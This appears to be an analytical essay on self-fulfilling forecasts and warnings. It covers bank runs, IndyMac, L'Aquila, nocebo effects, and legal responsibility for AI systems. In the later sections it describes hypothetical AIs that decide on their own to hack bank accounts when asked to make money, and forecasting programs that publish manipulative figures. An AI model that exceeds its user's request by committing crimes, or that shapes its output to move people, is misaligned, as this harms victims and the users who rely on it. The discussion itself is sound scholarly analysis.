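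If the chance of disaster is p, the expected number of deaths is 1,000p without a warning and 100p + 5 with one. The warning saves lives on balance when p is above 5/900, or about 0.56 percent.

Now suppose calmer wording would get just as many people out and cut the evacuation deaths to one. The table shows the expected deaths.

| Chance of disaster | Silence | Blunt warning | Calm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
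| 0.1% | 1.0 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

At one percent, an official who issues the blunt warning saves four lives on balance. She still acts wrongly if she knew about the calmer wording, because it would have saved eight. Defenders of double effect would agree, since they require the least harmful means.

But calm wording may persuade fewer people to leave. If 300 people then die in the disaster instead of 100, the calm warning's expected toll is 300p + 1. The blunt warning has the lower expected toll once the chance of disaster is above two percent.

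Even a justified warning will usually look like a mistake to anyone who judges it by its outcome. Suppose an official issues 100 blunt warnings, each about a separate 1 percent danger, and each evacuation kills five people. The official can expect no disaster to follow 99 of the warnings. In the one disaster expected to happen, the warning will save 900 people, compared with the 500 killed in all the evacuations.

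The calculation also gives equal weight to a death caused by the evacuation and a death that a warning would have prevented, although many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If each death from the evacuation counted ten times as much, the threshold would rise to about 5.6 percent. That weighting is hard to defend when everyone in the town faces the same risks, because the warning then makes each resident safer whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.56 percent. The extra weight makes more sense for bedridden patients, who may be in more danger from the journey than from the disaster.

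In this example, the warning has no effect on whether the disaster happens. But Version B's forecast raises the bank's chance of failure from ten percent to forty, and depositors who withdraw early do so partly at the expense of those who come late. A duty to warn is harder to establish when the warning creates most of the danger.

### A scenario that frightened investors

On a Sunday in February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay online called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. Investors reacted the next day, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about one percent and a fund of software shares fell by 4.8 percent, according to the Taipei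 Times (2026).

The essay was one of several causes. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* also mentions worries about new American tariffs and a tool that the AI company Anthropic released that day for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks use. IBM, which sells the computers that run much of the software written in COBOL, lost 13.2 percent of its value. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

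The two authors had different expectations. NDTV Profit's *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff* reported that James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, said he would not have made the essay free if he had thought it would move share prices. His co-author, Alap Shah, told Bloomberg TV that he had expected "a small reaction". Shah also said his own investment firm held bets against businesses it expected AI to disrupt. Citrini had no bets against the companies it named, according to NDTV Profit.

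If both men are telling the truth, neither intended the fall and only Shah foresaw any of it. But some reaction was foreseeable, because Citrini had more than 119,000 subscribers and investors had been selling shares for weeks over fears about AI. The essay's 30 million views were harder to foresee.

In a podcast interview transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), van Geelen complained that people ignore a disclaimer even in capital letters. He gave the scenario a 10 to 15 percent chance. Readers can use a percentage like that to judge how worried to be, which the label "scenario" doesn't let them do. Investors also didn't have to misread the label to react. In the essay, share prices fall 38 percent from their peak. If investors thought such a crisis would take 38 percent off current prices, raising its chance by less than three percentage points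 would justify a one percent fall.

Shah and Van Geelen probably had no duty to stay silent, since a serious risk that few people are discussing is worth writing about. But Shah owed readers a clear statement of his firm's bets. Van Geelen himself said he would not have named individual companies had he known how far the essay would spread. Readers would have lost little without the names, because the argument was about whole industries. The harm to most investors was brief. The software fund reached its low on that Monday and had gained more than 10 percent by March 19, as Gouws noted in *Technology is rain* (2026), so the main losers were people who sold in a hurry.

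### A letter about a failing bank

Senator Schumer's letter about IndyMac resembled the bank forecast more closely. The Office of Thrift Supervision blamed the bank's closing on the run that followed the letter's release. IndyMac partly supported this in a filing quoted by HousingWire, which said that Schumer had made his letters public and that the resulting press coverage had led customers to withdraw about $100 million on a Friday and Saturday.

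That was about half of one percent of its deposits. The whole run came to $1.3 billion, about seven percent of the $19.06 billion the bank held at the end of March, according to ABC7 New York. The letter may well have started the run, but a bank that cannot survive losing seven percent of its deposits has very little cash to spare.

Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) concluded that the run contributed to the timing of the bank's failure, but that the underlying cause was the unsafe way the bank had operated. IndyMac had made shaky loans against inflated property values, and the regulator should have acted more than two years earlier, as Los Angeles Times' *Regulators ignored ills at IndyMac* reported. The regulator had also let the bank backdate a payment from its parent company, which made its capital look healthier. John Reich, the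 regulator's director, called this "a relatively small factor" in the failure, according to Los Angeles Times' *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac*. His agency's lapses gave Reich his own reasons for emphasizing the letter.

On this evidence, Schumer's letter affected when the bank failed, but perhaps not whether it did. An earlier failure was not clearly worse even for depositors with more money than the insurance covered, because a bank that keeps losing money has less left to repay them.

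Schumer could have foreseen a run, whether or not he expected one. Jaret Seiberg, a policy analyst in Washington, said at the time that the letters could cause a run and bring the bank down, National Mortgage News reported.

Schumer accused the government of "blaming the fire on the person who called 9-1-1". The comparison fits sending the letter better than publishing it. Someone who calls 9-1-1 alerts the people who can put the fire out, and Schumer did that by sending his letter to the regulators. He needed a further reason to justify making it public, such as evidence that the regulators would not act unless depositors were watching. The inspector general's findings suggest that he might have had such a reason.

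### Reassurance at L'Aquila

By the end of March 2009, tremors had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists consider unreliable. The authorities reported him for spreading alarm and sent a national commission of experts to the city.

Just before the commission met on March 31, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, gave a television interview. He said the situation was favourable because the small tremors were releasing energy, an idea that seismologists reject. When the reporter suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, he agreed. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

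Many families in the area would leave the house after a tremor and spend the night outdoors. Relatives of some of the dead said their families had stayed inside that night because of the official reassurance. Prosecutors built their case around 29 of the deaths. They accused the scientists of assessing the risk carelessly and giving people misleading comfort, though newspapers abroad often reported that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake.

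In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to two years, which it suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

None of the defendants foresaw the earthquake, but the officials could certainly foresee that reassurance would make people less careful, because its purpose was to make them less anxious. In a phone call that police recorded, De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as "a media operation" to calm the public. (A court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.) Like version C when it publishes two percent to keep depositors calm, the officials intended to calm people but did not intend the deaths.

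They did not owe the city an evacuation. Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi studied the case in 2010 and concluded that evacuating before a possible earthquake is rarely worth the cost, because the chance of an earthquake usually stays very low even during a series of tremors. The three researchers recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings. De Bernardinis could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that old stone houses were the most dangerous places to be. That would have been true, and it would not have discouraged people from taking their own precautions.

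### Side effects that come from the warning

Doctors face the problem on a smaller scale whenever they describe a drug's side effects. In the nocebo effect, a patient feels worse because she expects to. Nicola Mondaini and colleagues tested this in 2007 with men taking finasteride for an enlarged prostate. They told about half of the men that the drug could cause sexual problems and did not tell the others. Among the 107 men who completed the study, 43.6 percent of those warned reported at least one such problem, compared with 15.3 percent of the others. Part of the difference may come from men noticing or mentioning problems they would otherwise have ignored.

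SAMSON, a British trial published in 2020, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year, each participant spent four months on statins, four on dummy pills and four on no pills, in random order, and rated their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 without pills, 15.4 on dummy pills and 16.3 on statins. Taking a pill that they believed might be a statin therefore accounted for about 90 percent of the extra symptoms. After the researchers showed participants their own results, half of them went back to taking statins, so a more complete explanation undid some of the harm.

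Sometimes only the wording needs to change. Dirk Varelmann and colleagues (2010) studied 140 women who were about to have an anaesthetic injection in the back before an epidural or a planned caesarean. Staff told some of them that it would feel like a big bee sting and be the worst part of the procedure. They told the others that the injection would numb the area and make them comfortable. The typical pain score was 5 out of 10 in the first group and 3 in the second. The women lost almost nothing by hearing the calmer wording, since none of them had to make a decision that depended on the sting.

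The finasteride result is harder to act on, because a man may reasonably refuse a drug that could affect his sex life. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about risks that matter to them. A doctor may withhold a risk only if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, and an ordinary nocebo effect would rarely be that serious. Rebecca Wells and Ted Kaptchuk have suggested that doctors tailor what they say about mild side effects to the patient and the drug. A doctor can also ask beforehand how much her patient wants to know. A bank forecaster cannot ask every depositor, and depositors who choose not to see the forecast will still suffer if others see it and withdraw their money.

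### Publishing, withholding and the options between

Version B's forecaster can also do more than publish or keep quiet. The table uses the earlier formula, in which each percentage point in the published figure adds 0.75 points to the chance of failure. The assumption is that good guidance, such as a clear note about deposit insurance, would halve that reaction.

| Option | Published figure | Chance of failure |
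|---|---|---|
| Publish plainly | 40% | 40% |
| Soften the figure | 10% | 17.5% |
| Publish with guidance | 16% | 16% |
| Publish nothing | None | 10% |
| Tell only the regulator | None | 10% or less |

Adding guidance works better here than softening the figure, and it is honest. If guidance halves readers' reaction, an assumption invented for this example, the fixed point falls from forty percent to sixteen. Research on health messages suggests that guidance matters. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples and found that frightening messages were more effective when they also told people what they could do about the danger. For a bank forecaster, though, getting people to act can also increase withdrawals, since advice to check the insurance limit may calm small savers but send large ones straight to the bank.

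The last two rows look best only because the table counts nothing except bank failures. Silence takes away depositors' chance to protect themselves, and a daily service that suddenly went silent could alarm people anyway. Telling only the regulator works if the regulator acts, but IndyMac's regulator did too little despite years of warning signs.

Security researchers have a partial answer to this problem. When they find a flaw in software, many of them tell the maker privately and announce that they will publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the maker time to repair the flaw but not the power to suppress the report. A forecaster could likewise warn a bank regulator privately, say that she will publish in a few days, and then publish the warning with guidance. She has less reason to wait if the danger is immediate or the regulator is part of the problem.

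### Whether to choose a forecast for its effects

A forecaster who chooses what to publish because of how readers will react is making a decision for them. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard object to this in the case of COVID-19 models, arguing that changing people's behaviour is never a legitimate purpose for a model. If scientists publish unlikely worst cases to make people stay at home, the public cannot weigh the drawbacks for itself.

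Ortmann calls this worry "performative paternalism" and separates four complaints within it. The complaints are that scientists hide what they are doing, take over a decision that belongs to somebody else, misdescribe the world, and may bring about a result that people reasonably reject. All four apply to the softened figure of ten percent, but hardly any apply to a sixteen percent forecast with a note about insurance, because the forecast is accurate and readers can see what the note is for. Some people also have permission to steer expectations. When the head of a central bank promises to defend a currency, everyone knows that he is trying to make the promise come true.

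Winsberg and Harvard propose that scientists offer conditional statements instead, such as "if you exercise, you will live longer". The patient who hears this decides whether to exercise. Ortmann replies that a bank run is different. An economist may correctly say that a run will start if ten percent of customers withdraw their money, but no single customer controls whether that many do. If the statement is publicized widely enough, it may also make people so nervous that a run starts after only five percent withdraw.

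Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues take a middle position. They allow people to judge a model's effects afterwards, but they don't want scientists to choose a model for the effects those scientists hope it will have. Ortmann argues that this requires scientists who foresee the effects to pretend that they don't.

Ortmann starts with a model that is already changing what it describes. The scientist can keep using it, say nothing more, or replace it. Each choice affects other people, and she can't get everyone's consent to any of them. Ortmann concludes that some paternalism is unavoidable and therefore justifiable. Ortmann's example is a model of climate policy in which every country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If governments believe the model, they may stop trying to cooperate, which would make it true. Ortmann and Walter Veit have argued that in such cases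 scientists should prefer more hopeful models if the evidence supports them equally well.

The argument shows that the scientist cannot avoid affecting people, but not that she should rely on her own view of what is good for them or that she may keep her reasons to herself. Ortmann doubts that disclosure is always practical, because a summary for policymakers has no room for a long account of its own influence. A bank forecaster, however, could make the disclosure in two sentences.

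A stronger reply to Winsberg and Harvard is that sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if issued. At the panic-prone bank described earlier, forecasts of five percent and ninety-five percent would be equally accurate, so telling the forecaster to report the facts and leave the consequences to others doesn't help her choose between them. Following a fixed rule, such as Heitzig's, would only pass the choice to whoever adopts the rule.

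If she publishes five percent because it keeps the bank open, she deceives nobody about its chances, and she can avoid hiding her purpose by explaining how she chose. People could still complain that the decision isn't hers to make, or that they wouldn't accept the result. Those complaints are weak here, because almost the only people with a reason to prefer ninety-five percent are those who have bet against the bank. They are much stronger in a pandemic, when one accurate forecast might lead to more infections and another to more closed schools. People reasonably disagree about that choice, so an elected government has a better claim to make it than the person who runs the model.

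## Who answers: the system, its makers or those who publish its output

Suppose version B's forecast starts a run, the bank fails, and the depositors who came too late ask who is responsible. The program computed the forty percent figure. Its developer designed it to take readers into account, and an editor published the figure without looking at anything else. The program can't apologize or compensate them. The developer can say that she didn't publish the number, and the editor that he didn't know what it would do.

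### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. His argument has roughly three premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do.
2. Nobody can adequately control or foresee the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning.
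3. The machine itself is not fit for blame.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes Matthias's claim that the manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour".

The second premise is weaker when the machine predicts how people will react to its output. Version B's developer may not know in advance which figure it will produce. But once it has produced one, she can check its estimate of how many depositors will withdraw their money if they see the figure, because version B needs that estimate to calculate the figure. So she can learn about the run before anyone reads the forecast, and she or the editor can withhold it.

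A gap in responsibility is more plausible for a program that has learned by trial and error which headlines people open. It has no representation of banks, so asking it whether a headline would lead to withdrawals would be useless. To find out, its developers would need to test the headlines on a few readers and observe how those readers react. If the developers released the program without testing it this way, they can still be asked to justify that decision.

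Even if nobody is to blame, the company may be answerable or liable. Deposit insurance already repays insured depositors regardless of who caused a bank's failure.

Blame sometimes falls on whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for failures of systems they barely control. The driver bore some blame, since federal investigators found that she had been distracted. But at a forecasting service, an editor who only pressed "publish" could easily take the blame for a decision the developer made months before.

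### A prediction that nobody read

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use a system's own predictions as evidence of what its developer should have known. The law can treat people as knowing such facts, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Courts already use companies' internal risk studies in this way. A drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable if its own clinical data predicted it, and a developer whose system logged a warning about withdrawals would be in a similar position. Courts would also treat the system's goals as evidence of its makers' intent and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were, but the system itself would never be a defendant.

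A prediction that nobody read does not give the developer actual knowledge, so an unread log would not prove a crime that requires it. Negligence requires less than actual knowledge, and American product law treats sellers as if they knew what reasonable testing would have revealed.

Mukherjee and Chang also cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lacked the radio receivers their crews needed to hear weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held that following the custom of the trade was not always a defence, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The developer has a weaker excuse than the tugboat owners because she already has the warning and only has to read it.

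Reading every warning could be expensive, though. Hand's well-known formula treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost $50,000 a year to read all of a system's warnings. If the company could expect to prevent ten losses of $20,000 each, it would be negligent not to read them, because $50,000 is less than $200,000. If it could expect to prevent only one, it would not be. Version B makes one forecast a day, so checking its estimate of withdrawals costs almost nothing.

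Mukherjee and Chang would also hold developers responsible for knowing about risks described in their training data, although they leave it to courts to decide how far this goes. Without a strict limit, this responsibility is too broad, because the training data of a large language model describe nearly every danger that anyone has written about, so almost no harm would count as unforeseeable. A more reasonable test would be whether a careful developer would have asked the system about the risk. A developer should ask how depositors would react to a forecast of bank failures, but has no reason to ask this about a rainfall forecast.

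If courts use logs against companies, companies may stop keeping them. Gervais and Nay suggest in *The Phantom Agent* that courts could draw adverse inferences against a company that controls a system but can't explain what it did. A company that stopped its system from making predictions about readers could also be found at fault, like a tugboat owner who refused to buy a radio that would have warned of a storm.

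The developer and the editor may each know only some of the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a corporation's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. A court could therefore treat a forecasting company as knowing that its figure would cause a run, even if the editor didn't know. If the developer and publisher are separate firms, this rule does not combine their knowledge.

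Someone who shares Zimmerman's strict view of ignorance could accept constructive knowledge as a legal rule and still deny that the developer is morally to blame if it never occurred to her to look.

### Negligence, products and chatbots

In a negligence case, American courts may use foreseeability to decide whether the defendant owed anyone a duty of care, whether she was careless, and whether the harm was closely enough connected to her carelessness. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable often depends on how the court describes it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that controls the devices in a home. It turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, something nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned. Nobody could have foreseen exactly that sequence, but it was foreseeable that an agent in charge of a stove might malfunction and injure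 someone.

Abungu wants courts to use the broader description when they decide whether the developer had a duty, and to keep the detailed inquiry for later stages so that developers would not have to pay for every freak accident. The argument rests on what Abungu calls "abstraction choices". Developers often choose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, and it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

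A developer might reply that she had no choice because no interpretable system could do the same job. She could still have decided not to release the system, but then her broader duty comes from using a risky technology rather than from a bad design. Abungu's proposal also covers only personal injuries, physical or mental, that highly autonomous agents cause, so it excludes lost savings. Such a rule is less needed for Version B's makers anyway, because they can foresee the run itself and not just some harm of that general kind.

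Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. But American courts have often treated software as information rather than a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court took this view of a tool that judges used to assess risk. A published bank forecast seems similar to that tool.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who took his own life after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot. According to the complaint, the company had designed the chatbot to keep users engaged and had not provided adequate safeguards. The company replied that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. The judge distinguished the chatbot's words from its design and allowed a product liability claim to proceed. She said she was not prepared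 to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

As Gervais and Nay read the decision, the judge focused on whether the defendants knew or should have known that users could become emotionally dependent. She allowed the claims to go forward but did not decide whether the allegations were true. Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that Google also remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed underlying technology while knowing the risks.

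A company can know that some users will react badly without knowing which ones. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this is about 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. The estimate does not show that the chatbot caused anyone's symptoms, but after publishing it, OpenAI could hardly claim it had never expected to have vulnerable users.

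The distinction between words and design would also matter in the bank example. A depositor who sued over version B's figure would be complaining about information, but if a program had learned to send her the most alarming headlines, she could complain about its design and would have a better argument under *Garcia*.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

The hardest case for the law may be a company that keeps the forecasting models with the best record each year and, as a result, ends up with one that sets off panics. Nobody at the company intended a panic, and people disagree about whether the model could intend anything.

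In a 2024 article, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. According to Gervais and Nay's summary, the law can either ascribe an intention to such agents or hold someone to an objective standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Under the objective standard, a court would ask whether a careful company would have checked if its best models were causing the failures they predicted. The court could find the company negligent without deciding what went on inside the model or what anyone was thinking. But some legal claims require intention, and carelessness is not enough for those.

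Gervais and Nay would sometimes let courts treat the machine's conduct as intentional, for a particular legal purpose and without making the machine a legal person. They propose five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is, with finance among their examples.

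Gervais and Nay ran experiments in which AI agents faced a series of failures in fifty trials and never drifted from their assigned goal. They take this as evidence that persistence is more than an appearance.

Critics might say that this in effect makes the machine a person. Gervais and Nay reply that responsibility stays with the company, as it does when an employee causes harm at work. A court could also treat conduct as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

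Their factors do not distinguish the panic-favouring model from an honest version B. Both work in finance, choose a figure without instructions and keep pursuing accuracy, and depositors rely on both. The factors help a court decide whether a system acts purposefully, but not whether a panic was among its purposes. For that, the court would need something like the tests of intention that computer scientists have proposed.

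Hilbert looks for intention in the people who build, run and use the system. People choose what it should optimize, what data to train it on, where to use it and with what safeguards. Users choose what to ask it, and those who run or use it must respond if it starts to cause harm. Hilbert would have courts examine what each person intended and could foresee at each stage, and divide liability accordingly.

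Hilbert compares developers to people who make dice. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way intends that result. Someone who makes a fair die doesn't intend any particular roll, but she chose the range of results and can be responsible for foreseeable harm within it. Version C's owner is like the first maker. The company with the panic-favouring model is more like the second, because it never chose a panic but did choose a selection process that rewarded panics.

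This is a good way to find the relevant people, but their intentions establish less about responsibility than Hilbert suggests. A company can choose accuracy as a goal without intending everything that results from pursuing it. Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their ends, but this doesn't cover side effects. To connect the company to the panic, Hilbert has to rely on foreseeability, as negligence law does.

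All three approaches make people or companies pay, and they would usually give similar results in cases of carelessness. They differ more when a claim requires intention and no person had the required intention. Gervais and Nay could then attribute the machine's purposeful conduct to the company, while Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would not by itself establish intention.

Proof is a problem for all of them, because a depositor can't inspect the model. Hilbert suggests that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume the system was defective unless the company shows it took adequate care. The company has the records, so this is fairer than asking the depositor to find the fault. She would still have to show that the forecast caused her loss.

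### Whom people see as the cause

Ordinary people's judgments matter here because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments in which British and American participants read fictional stories about hacked bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much it was to blame for them and how well it could have foreseen them.

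In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to generate money. The system decided on its own to do this by hacking accounts. On average, participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses. The second experiment, with a little over 50 people in each group, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the story said | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
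|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed an AI more when it chose the crime itself, but whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. People blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a man decided to hack the accounts, the man's average blame rating was about 94.

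The fourth experiment added the system's developer. In one story, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not done enough testing to find out. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both, which suggests that people don't see insufficient testing as much of an excuse. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the user ordered the crime in the first story and only made a vague request in the second. Averaged over the two stories, participants gave the developer 71 for causing the losses, the AI 64 and the user 62.

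Mentioning the developer lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the user's average blame rating was 28 in this version and 50 when the AI was a single system. The user had done the same thing in both versions, and participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. So a company might reduce the blame it receives by describing its system as many separate parts.

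These participants blamed the machine a good deal and also blamed the developer, so they did not behave as if there were a responsibility gap. But in every story a human or machine had chosen to commit a crime, and no harm came from frightened people reacting to a true statement. The results are therefore little help in predicting how a jury would see version B.

### What developers and publishers owe in advance

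Developers and publishers also have duties before anything goes wrong. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) discusses those duties for tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

In an invented example, police arrest Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, for possessing drugs he meant to sell. A tool rates him as high risk, so the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. Another prisoner extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man for the gang. The prediction comes true because the judge acted on it, but anyone checking the tool's record would count it as a success.

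Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that cases like Terrell's are possible because courts use risk scores in sentencing and there is evidence that prison can make people more likely to offend again. They do not claim to have found a real case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court mentioned a defendant's high score when it refused him probation. It later said that it would have imposed the same sentence whether or not it had considered the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen answer that the court should have asked whether the sentence would have been the same if the score had been different.

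Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that developers have a duty to provide a separate prediction for each decision the judge might make. Suppose a defendant's chance of committing another crime is 60 percent if he goes to prison and 30 percent if he gets probation. If the tool reports only the 60 percent, the judge can't tell that prison would double the risk. A judge who sees both figures has a duty to consider the sentence's effects. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no tool that offered such predictions, and they would hold developers accountable for any harm that results from leaving them out.

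That standard is demanding because a developer may not have enough records of similar people who received different sentences. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept that meeting it could make the tools more expensive, but they do not call for a ban. Judges who rely on their own impressions can also make their predictions come true, and their reasoning is harder to inspect.

At one point they also say that developers must ensure that the tools predict only behaviour that does not depend on the prediction. This is hard to satisfy, because what Terrell does later will always depend partly on his sentence. The duty to give separate predictions is easier to defend, and it leaves the court to decide what to do about the difference between them.

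Version B's developer could meet the same duty by giving the publisher a short list of the bank's chances of failure under each option. The chance is ten percent if the service publishes nothing, forty percent if it publishes the plain figure and sixteen percent if it adds guidance that halves the reaction. Ortmann objected to conditional statements because no single depositor controls whether there is a run. But the publisher controls what it publishes, so it can use the list to choose among the options.

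A publisher who has seen the list can't say that the run was a surprise. If the developer passes on only the forty percent, she is partly responsible for the publisher's ignorance, but an editor who publishes bank forecasts for a living should have asked how they affect banks. If the company lets the program publish automatically, the editor may have had no chance to ask. The people who set it up that way then have to explain why nobody was there to stop a forecast that the program had predicted would cause a run.
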